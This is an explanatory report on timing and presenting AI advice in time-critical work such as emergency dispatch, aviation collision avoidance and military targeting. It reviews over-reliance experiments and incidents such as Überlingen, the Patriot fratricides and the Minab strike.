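With guidance, players scored an estimated 267 more points per round and rescued about two more victims for every 100 moves. They did not save significantly more victims in total, so the higher scores probably came from losing fewer points on decoys and dead victims.

Pressing the key also showed the victims' health for five seconds, and players had no other way to see it. The benefit may therefore have come from the health figures rather than the model's advice. The obvious comparison would be a display of those figures without a language model.

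Eye tracking showed that players with guidance spent less time looking at the game and more looking at the chat window. The drop in time spent on the game was about 60 percent smaller among "experts", who also scanned the scene more actively. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as experts checking the advice against the scene while novices relied on it. But they had sorted players by their results on two short tests, which involved tracking moving objects and finding shapes, so experts didn't need any rescue experience. The groups did not differ significantly in how much more time they spent on the chat window or in how much guidance improved their scores. The researchers never tested wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the experts' extra attention to the game would help them catch mistakes.

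In the game, victims lost health each time the player moved, so a player could stand still and read a briefing without harming anyone, as long as the round didn't end. On a real emergency call, the patient gets worse while the dispatcher reads. The published results combine the one-sentence instructions with the longer briefings, so they don't show whether the extra sentences helped.

### Omissions and invented details

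A language model can also leave out something important or add something that nobody said. A model might summarize the call from the kitchen as "Man collapsed, not awake, breathing, wife present." Every word has some basis in the call, but the summary omits that he is only "sort of" breathing, in gasps. A colleague who read it while sending the ambulance would have no reason to suspect a cardiac arrest. If the model added "no heart problems", though the caller never mentioned his heart, the colleague might rule out a cardiac arrest.

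Invented details and omissions need different safeguards. A reader can check for invented details if each statement links to the moment in the recording that supports it. Links help less with omissions, because the reader does not know what to look for. For the few facts that determine what happens next, a designer can use fixed fields that stay visible when empty. The field for breathing would quote the caller and give the time she spoke, and the field for heart problems would read "not asked". Fixed fields work only for facts that the designer expected to matter, so the dispatcher also needs quick access to the recording.

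An evaluator can test such summaries by taking recorded calls with known outcomes, listing the facts that should affect the response, and counting how many of them the model omits or changes and how many other facts it invents. Omitting the gasps should count for far more than omitting the colour of the front door. The evaluator also needs to test summaries partway through a call, because the dispatcher will not have heard the whole conversation when deciding what to do. If the caller first says her husband is breathing and then describes gasps, a summary that omits the gasps is out of date, even if it was accurate 10 seconds earlier.

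### When an explanation is worth its reading time

Like any other item on a screen, an explanation has to earn its reading time. It saves time overall only if checking the tool's answer is quicker than solving the problem afresh. Some checks will not settle the matter, and the person will then have to work out the answer anyway. On average, the explanation saves time if

c < q × s

where c is the time needed to read and check the explanation, q is the share of cases in which the check settles the matter, and s is the time needed to work out the answer without help.

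Suppose that a dispatcher needs 25 seconds to interpret a call unaided. One tool highlights the words "sort of breathing" and replays a gasp. Checking this takes 6 seconds and settles the matter on 80 percent of calls. The average time is 6 + 0.2 × 25, or 11 seconds, which is much faster. Another tool displays a paragraph about how its model weighed the caller's words. This takes 15 seconds to read and settles the matter on only 40 percent of calls, for an average of 30 seconds. The dispatcher would be better off ignoring it. (These figures are invented.)

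If the dispatcher would otherwise follow the tool without checking, the explanation helps only when it exposes an error. If the first tool is wrong on 10 percent of calls and the check catches half of those errors, the dispatcher catches one error in every 20 calls, and those 20 checks take two minutes in total. Catching a missed cardiac arrest could easily justify that time, but catching a misspelt street name that the ambulance crew would have recognised anyway could not.

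An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. A fluent explanation of why a patient is probably breathing normally gives the dispatcher more to read and may make them more confident, but it doesn't help them check whether it is true. Replaying the patient's gasp is more useful because the dispatcher can judge the sound directly.

Sometimes a person has time to check one claim but not the whole conclusion. According to Crowe, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report that Flight 655 was descending and the decision to fire. Nobody could have reviewed all the evidence about the aircraft's identity in that time, but a glance at a readout would have shown that it was above 11,000 feet, and a plot of its path would have shown that it was still climbing.

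## Deciding when and how to recommend an action

A display can help a dispatcher understand a call while leaving the choice of action to them. If the software also recommends an action, the dispatcher may choose faster but may also stop forming their own judgement. Designers can show the recommendation before or after the dispatcher decides, restrict it to certain calls, or list several options instead of one.

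| Design | On the emergency call | Cost in time | Risk of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice before | "Start compressions" appears while the dispatcher is still listening | Reading the advice, and checking it if there is time | High, because the advice becomes the starting point |
| Advice after | The dispatcher records a judgement, then sees the recommendation | A full unaided decision, plus time to reconsider | Usually lower, but the dispatcher may also ignore good advice |
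| Advice on some calls | The recommendation appears only when it differs from the dispatcher's judgement | None on most calls | The dispatcher may take silence for approval |
| Several options | "Start compressions" and "Ask about breathing again" appear together | Comparing the options | Possibly lower for each option, but all of them may be wrong |

A list of options fits badly with how experts work under pressure. The fire officers whom Klein and colleagues interviewed seldom compared alternatives, and a list makes people compare them. A list is most useful when two actions seem about equally good and one quick question, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, would decide between them.

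### An experiment with invented patients

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared giving people advice before and after they made an initial choice. Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens. The screen showed everything they needed, including each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules, such as "migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure: tranquilizers". They used the rules to choose one of five medicines. The best choice scored 1 point, a second medicine that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and the rest scored nothing.

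The AI recommended the best medicine on 60 percent of puzzles, the second-best on 20 percent and a wrong one on 20 percent, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a short reason. The researchers randomly assigned people to no advice, advice before, advice after, or a mix of all three that changed from puzzle to puzzle. To create time pressure, they showed one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. When the puzzle clock reached zero, it turned red and kept counting, but people could continue working. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

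In the first experiment, 159 people worked four shifts of five minutes, with the clocks on in every other shift.

| First experiment | Score, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.58 | 63 | – | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Advice before | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Advice after | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
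| Mix | 0.70 | 61 | 59% | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

People decided faster when the advice came before their own initial decision than when it came after, with or without the clocks. The clocks did not significantly increase over-reliance on the advice. However, the comparison was flawed because people who had already worked against the clocks kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked a single 20-minute session, either with clocks throughout or with none.

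| Second experiment | Score, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice before | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without clocks, the three kinds of advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With clocks, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who saw it after answering, and they followed bad advice more often. The two groups scored about the same.

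When people saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure, but the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. About 40 percent of puzzles came with bad advice, and half of that advice still earned half a point, so following it did less damage than the rise in over-reliance might suggest. For a real patient, a half-right treatment can be worth much less than half the right one.

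At these speeds, a person working against the clock would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if the advice came before, scoring 22 points, and about 22 puzzles if it came after, scoring 17. Giving advice before is therefore better for clearing a queue. For a single patient, the choice depends on how much harm the extra 14 seconds would do.

### Who did better than the AI

Swaroop and colleagues then split the participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad advice. Only the group that followed it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. Under time pressure, the other group did better than people without advice but not significantly better than the AI alone, so their own work added little to its recommendations.

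This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who rejects bad advice will tend to score better on those puzzles. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Over-reliance in the first half of a session also predicted over-reliance in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict it, so a designer who wanted to adapt the advice to individual users would have to observe each person at work.

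Adapting the timing of advice in this way might help. Among people who received the mix and worked under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55 percent on hard puzzles with advice before and 70 percent with advice after. The other group scored about the same on hard puzzles either way and was faster with advice before. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. The puzzles were also new to everyone, so the study did not test the pattern recognition that an experienced dispatcher relies on.

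### Why time pressure has different effects

In other experiments, too, people short of time leaned on advice they had already seen. For the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, with an AI prediction on the screen from the start. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, and participants knew enough to question the result. Extra time weakened the anchoring effect of the advice: participants rejected 48 percent of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, although only 58 percent of the predictions they saw were right.

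Experts also relied more on advice when they had to hurry. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than ten years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second timer ran and the picture blurred before time ran out. The researchers scored how far each final answer moved from the expert's first estimate towards the AI's. An expert who first estimated 40 percent, saw an AI estimate of 60 and answered 50 would score 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it.

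The same experts showed signs of confirmation bias. When they had been wrong on their own, they gave more weight to the AI's estimate if it was close to their earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen this bias but concluded that time pressure had weakened it. Their evidence is indirect. They measured how much the gap between the final answer and the AI's estimate grew as the gap between the AI's estimate and the expert's earlier one grew. That figure fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the timer, but it would also fall if hurried experts gave the AI more weight on every image, which the other result suggests they did.

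*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) suggests the opposite. Participants saw the AI's advice only after giving a first answer, and the study separately limited the time for that answer and the time for reconsidering it. Shortening the time for the first answer had different effects on a spatial reasoning task and a counting task. People generally tended to keep their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider.

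These results are consistent with each other if hurried people keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's when advice comes before they decide and their own when it comes after. Changing their own answer takes time, so a dispatcher who has already recorded "breathing normally" and has three seconds to read a warning will probably leave the entry alone, even if the warning is right. A designer who shows advice after a first decision therefore has to leave time for a second one. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and they measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured how often people followed advice, good or bad, so less reliance in their study was not necessarily an improvement.

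People whose own answer is little better than a guess have less judgment of their own to rely on. In Haduong and Smith (2024), *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right about 55 percent of the time without help. They answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. The advice was wrong on half of the reviews. When people could earn a bonus only by finishing within 30 seconds, their accuracy fell slightly and they more often dropped a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. The limit made them rush and finish in about 20 seconds on average, so a visible countdown can do harm even when it allows more than enough time.

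### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they see or accept its advice. The tool can show its advice only after the person has made an initial decision, delay it, or hide it until the person asks for it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes experiments at Harvard in which such measures worked better than explanations when the AI's suggestions were wrong. However, participants disliked them, and people already inclined to reason things through benefited most, so those who most need cognitive forcing may benefit least from it.

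Under a deadline, the main drawback of requiring a first answer is the time it takes. This added 14 seconds per puzzle in the second alien experiment, but the delay need not be large. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing people the AI's findings from the start of an X-ray reading with showing them only after a first diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that the time spent did not differ. A likely reason is that people reading an X-ray have to study the image either way, while people solving a logic puzzle can check the AI's reason and skip most of the rules. Requiring a first answer adds the most time on tasks where the advice would have replaced the most work.

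Showing advice only on request saves time when nobody asks, but asking does not make people sceptical of the advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports a study in which people could open a chatbot while answering questions, and did so for more than half. After opening it, they followed correct advice over 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was about 46 percent without the chatbot. With access to it, accuracy was 71 percent when its advice was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. People probably asked when they were least sure of the answer, which would have made the chatbot's errors hard to spot.

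### Paying people to think

Over-reliance can also be a reasonable response to effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who knows how accurate both they and the AI are. This person will accept the AI's answer if

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − e / (r + c)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, e is the cost of working out the answer, r is the reward for a correct answer and c is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the effort costs 1 point, a correct answer earns 6 and a wrong one loses 4. The person will then accept advice from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. A deadline makes effort more expensive and so widens this gap, while higher stakes narrow it.

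Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for independent work in an experiment with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Each time, they could accept the AI's answer or classify the picture themselves.

| | No bonus | Bonus for any picture solved correctly | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
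| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but some people chose to "solve" a picture and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. This was most common when every picture carried a bonus. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on pictures that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50 to 57 percent.

The gains in accuracy are much less certain than the fall in reliance. Groups of 60 people are normally too small to reveal such small overall differences, and the reported significance depends on how the researchers weighted the participants. Even if the targeted bonus made people more accurate, it did not help them get more answers right before time ran out. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures completed gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 without a bonus.

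Penalties for mistakes also slowed people down. When Haduong and Smith deducted money for each wrong judgement of a review, people spent 40 percent longer on the first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Extra thought does little for people who don't know what to look for. A dispatch centre's rules also act as penalties, though probably not financial ones. If managers question every dispatcher who overrules the software and nobody who follows it, overruling it becomes riskier for them.

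### Saving the effort for doubtful cases

A designer can slow people down on just the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among many cases. If extra time helps people when the AI's confidence is low but not when it is high, the best plan is to spend the minimum time on the high-confidence cases and all the remaining time on the low-confidence ones. Suppose a reviewer has an average of 15 seconds per case and needs at least 10 for each. If the AI's confidence is low on a third of the cases, each of those gets 25 seconds, since one-third of 25 plus two-thirds of 10 is 15.

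In the second experiment, people had 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest. Overall, they performed about as well as when the time was divided evenly or at random. The plan did help them reject wrong predictions the AI was unsure about, if they could also see how confident it was. But it leaves people the least time to catch errors the AI makes confidently. It also suits a queue, such as the Welsh desk's list of incoming calls, better than a single emergency, because a dispatcher can't take time from a patient whose heart has already stopped and give it to another.

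A tool can also withhold its advice when the person is likely to do better alone. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Noti and Chen, who trained software to show a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right than the human. This improved people's predictions of which defendants would reoffend. Noti and Chen also found that people relied more on advice when they saw it less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same effect, but only without the clocks. With the clocks on, people who were shown advice up front on only some puzzles did not over-rely on it more than those who always saw it, perhaps because time pressure had already raised their reliance.

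The most selective version checks a decision after the person has made it and interrupts only if something seems seriously wrong. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, studied one such tool, AI Consult. At several points in a visit, a language model checked what the clinician had entered in the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red marked a serious concern, which the clinician had to look at before continuing, though the decision was still the clinician's.

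The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. But patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. Penda actively encouraged its staff to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might see less benefit. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so results from other groups would be useful.

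Checking a decision after the clinician makes it is a promising design for time-critical work. A clinician whose decision raises no concern loses almost no time, and one who gets a red warning has already formed a view to compare it with. The evidence is less promising because it comes from clinic visits, which last many minutes. On a call where the patient needs compressions within 90 seconds, a check that waits for the dispatcher's decision may find an error too late to correct it without a harmful delay.

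### Fast advice and slow advice

If forming a first judgement protects people from bad advice, a slightly slower tool might be safer than an instant one. Baker, Hinton and colleagues tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026). Their 17 participants watched a dark virtual landscape from a drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The AI showed its judgement by colouring a marker. The fast AI did this at once and was right 78 percent of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds longer and was right 90 percent of the time.

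| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of simulated eight-person teams when the AI was wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

Only the first two rows describe what people did. For the last row, a computer combined the separate answers of people who had never worked together, so they could not talk each other into or out of a mistake. The simulation produced more than 11 million team decisions, but all came from the same 17 people, so the large number does not make the result more general.

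The difference between the individuals is consistent with the idea that waiting gives people time to form their own view. However, the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and accuracy. The published account is also inconsistent about whether the objects were equally hard to see throughout or the difficulty alternated between blocks.

When the first two rows are weighted by how often each AI was right, people's overall accuracy is about 79 percent with the fast AI and 87 percent with the slow one. People using the fast AI therefore did about as well as it would have done alone, and people using the slow AI did slightly worse than it would have. On this evidence, designers should neither delay advice on purpose nor give up much accuracy to make it instant.

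### A rule for choosing

The comparison between gathering more information and acting at once also works for the timing of advice. Advice after is worth the delay if

(a₂ − a₁) × V > d × t

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of correct decisions with advice before and advice after, V is the value of a correct decision over a wrong one, t is the extra time that advice after takes, and d is the harm done by each second of delay.

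Suppose again that a correct decision is worth 100 points more than a wrong one. In the second alien experiment with the clocks on, advice after raised the average score by 0.02, or 2 points, and took 14 seconds longer. That gain justifies the wait only if each second of delay loses less than 0.14 points. For over-reliers on hard puzzles, the gain was 15 points. People who received the mix took 23 seconds longer with advice after than with advice before, which puts the limit for over-reliers on these puzzles at about 0.65 points per second. If each second of delay deducts 0.4 points, advice before is better on average, but advice after is better for over-reliers on hard puzzles.

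Waiting for the person's first judgement adds almost no time if they have to record one anyway. Dispatchers often enter whether the patient is breathing normally, and the software can wait for that entry. If the dispatcher enters "not normal", no recommendation needs to appear. If the entry is "normal" but the software has detected probable gasps, it can prompt the dispatcher to ask again. If there is no entry after 40 seconds, the recommendation can appear anyway, because waiting longer for an independent judgement may do more harm than over-reliance would.

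When the job requires no such entry and each second matters, showing advice before the person decides is the better starting point, if the tool is more accurate than hurried people working alone. If it is less accurate, the designer should show only the evidence, without a recommendation.

The rule needs numbers that are hard to get. Even the second alien experiment, with 316 people, was too small to distinguish a 2-point difference in accuracy from chance, and few dispatch centres could run a larger one. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, although missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than starting compressions on someone who has fainted. The designer can weight errors by severity, but then needs to know how each design affects each kind of error.

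Reliance may also change as people gain experience with a tool, and they can learn the wrong lesson from that experience. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a simulated naval battle with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision, but saw the outcome only after a series of decisions. After a bad result, they often could not tell which decisions had caused it, and they blamed the wrong adviser. Dispatchers, too, may find out only days later, if at all, whether a patient's heart had stopped. Unless the centre sends them the outcome together with the advice they saw, they have little chance of learning when to overrule the tool.

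## Dividing approval and execution between person and machine

After the dispatcher or the software has chosen an action, one of them has to carry it out. The ten-level scale distinguishes many ways to share this last step, but most designs use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | On the emergency call | If the dispatcher is busy with something else |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts on an instruction | The screen shows "Start compressions" and the dispatcher talks the caller through them | Nothing happens |
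| The machine acts on consent | Recorded instructions play once the dispatcher presses a key | Nothing happens |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The recording plays after a countdown unless the dispatcher cancels it | The recording plays |
| The machine acts alone under limits set earlier | The recording plays at once if the probability of an arrest is above a limit chosen by the dispatch centre | The recording plays |

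If the dispatcher doesn't respond, the first two arrangements can leave a dying patient without compressions, while the other two can start compressions on someone who has only fainted. Asking for consent also gives no protection if the dispatcher presses the key on every alert without looking.

### How long a veto window has to be

A person can use a veto only if

window > time to notice + time to understand + time to respond

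Suppose a dispatcher takes 3 seconds to notice a countdown, 8 to check the software's evidence and 2 to cancel, or 13 in total. With a 5-second countdown, the recording starts before the dispatcher has finished checking. A 15-second countdown leaves 2 seconds to spare, but it is too short if the dispatcher is on the radio for the first 10 seconds and so needs 23.

The table compares four designs, assuming that the dispatcher is on the radio for 3 alerts in 10, that 10 of every 100 alerts are wrong, and that a completed check catches half of the errors. (These figures are invented.)

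| Design | Wrong alerts checked in time, per 100 alerts | Wrong alerts stopped | Average delay before a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-second veto | 0 | 0 | 5 s |
| 15-second veto | 7 | 3.5 | 15 s |
| 25-second veto | 10 | 5 | 25 s |
| Consent | 10 | 5 | 16 s |

The 5-second veto gives the dispatcher no control. Consent stops as many errors as the 25-second veto and starts the recording 9 seconds sooner on average. A veto is more useful when the dispatcher might be away for a minute or more, because it limits how long the patient waits.

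Countdowns can also overlap. If three 15-second countdowns start together and each check takes 13 seconds, the dispatcher can finish only one check before all three run out. The time allowed for a response must include the time the machine takes to stop, and some actions can't be stopped once they have begun.

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system that leaves even less time than these countdowns. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates the time to their closest approach by dividing distance by closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The US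 Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011) gives these nominal warning times:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Left after a 5-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 15 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 20 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 25 s |
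| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 30 s |

The system's designers assumed that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds of the first instruction, and within 2.5 seconds if a later one strengthens or reverses it. At a typical climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, a pilot with 25 seconds of warning can climb about 500 feet if they respond in 5 seconds, and about 375 feet if they take 10. These figures ignore the time the aircraft needs to reach that climb rate.

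In five seconds, a pilot can hear an instruction and move the controls, but hardly has time to check the instruction against other information. So in practice the software decides on the manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre, and the pilots can take over if they disagree.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews comply, or one complies and the other flies level. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

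| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 s | The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 s | TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending because of TCAS |
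| 8 s | TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept following the controller. The controller, who was handling two workstations alone, had noticed the conflict late. His equipment did not show him either crew's TCAS instructions, so he repeated his own instruction without knowing that it put both aircraft on the same path.

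The investigators criticised how regulators and airlines had introduced TCAS as well as what the people involved did that night. International rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Aviation authorities later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also changed the software to reverse its advice more reliably when one crew flies against it.

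During an emergency call, software could tell the caller to start chest compressions while the dispatcher tells her to wait. The designer has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and show the dispatcher what the software has already told the caller.

### Including slow pilots in the calculation

TCAS assumes a standard pilot response, but real pilots vary. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a model in which the response is uncertain. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe the approach in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). The designers assign a very high cost to a collision and smaller costs to alerts, reversals and stronger instructions. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds, time to closest approach and current advice, a computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected cost:

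expected cost of advice a in state s = cost of a now + Σ P(s′) × lowest expected cost from s′

Here s′ is a state the aircraft might be in one second later, and P(s′) is its probability if the system gives advice a. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, so it has already calculated the cost of each later state. It stores the results in a table before the aircraft flies. In flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors and looks up the costs, weighting them if the state is uncertain.

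In one simple model, a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of responding during each second, so the average delay is 5 seconds. If a manoeuvre must begin within 10 seconds to work, (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 percent, of pilots will start too late, even though the average delay is half that. Alerting 5 seconds earlier cuts the share who start too late to 6 percent but also warns crews about aircraft that would have passed safely. ACAS X balances these two problems, and in simulations it lowered both the risk of collision and the number of unnecessary alerts compared with TCAS.

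The system's advice depends on values that people chose. If the designers penalize alerts too lightly, pilots may receive so many that they stop responding within the time assumed in the model.

TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend near the ground, because a command to descend could send an aircraft into the ground and aircraft near a runway often fly close together without danger. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report shows that the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. They received no instruction because TCAS does not issue one below about 900 feet during a descent. The flight recorder shows that they pulled up sharply only about one second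 before impact.

The board's final report listed the limits of both aircraft's warning systems among the factors behind the accident. Nineteen seconds would have been enough time to carry out an instruction, but the crew first had to find the helicopter at night against the city's lights. This does not prove that TCAS should give instructions at 300 feet, where a wrong one could cause a different accident. A system that alerted crews earlier and showed the other aircraft's position more precisely would not need to choose a manoeuvre for them.

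### Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war

Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, can be set to require an operator's approval for each launch or to fire automatically at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the jet, but nobody was hurt.

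The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its classification criteria covered many kinds of missile and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given its crew a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

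The board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on the ones they would face in Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm. A minute is enough time for a veto, according to the arithmetic above, but it helped little here because the crew lacked the information and practice to doubt the classification.

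In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which crews might have no time to consider each target, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification could kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

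The F/A-18 incident involved a different failure. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot radars showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The commander meant only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed them to fire. Designers can make this mistake less likely by requiring separate commands to prepare a weapon and to let it fire, and by showing the current mode on both the crew's and the commander's screens.

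### Keeping weapon release with the pilot

The weapons experiment that supports leaving the final choice to the person also shows a drawback of doing so. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator, steering along a path, watching a panel of lights and gauges, and dealing with about one ground target a minute. In the automated trials, either the computer or the pilot released the weapon.

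Pilots corrected problems on the panel about half a second faster when they controlled weapon release (3.28 seconds instead of 3.81), but they steered more accurately when the computer did everything. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but this depends on whether correcting panel problems half a second faster matters more than steering precisely. The paper's averages also show larger steering errors with automation than by hand, which contradicts its conclusion that automation helped.

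The experiment provides little evidence about whether consent prevents wrongful attacks. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, and when it fired by itself, pilots missed the error only once. They had been told to watch for such errors and had to count the correct hits. The targets were also cubes, spheres and pyramids, so a pilot could see whether the computer was right. An officer who approves a building as a target from a database entry may not be able to check it by sight.

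### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that identifies possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped planners sort this information and set priorities. Both were decision-support tools, and people decided what to attack. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

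One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

Most accounts of the cause begin with outdated information. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. An intelligence analyst had recorded changes there years earlier, but staff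 missed the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder.

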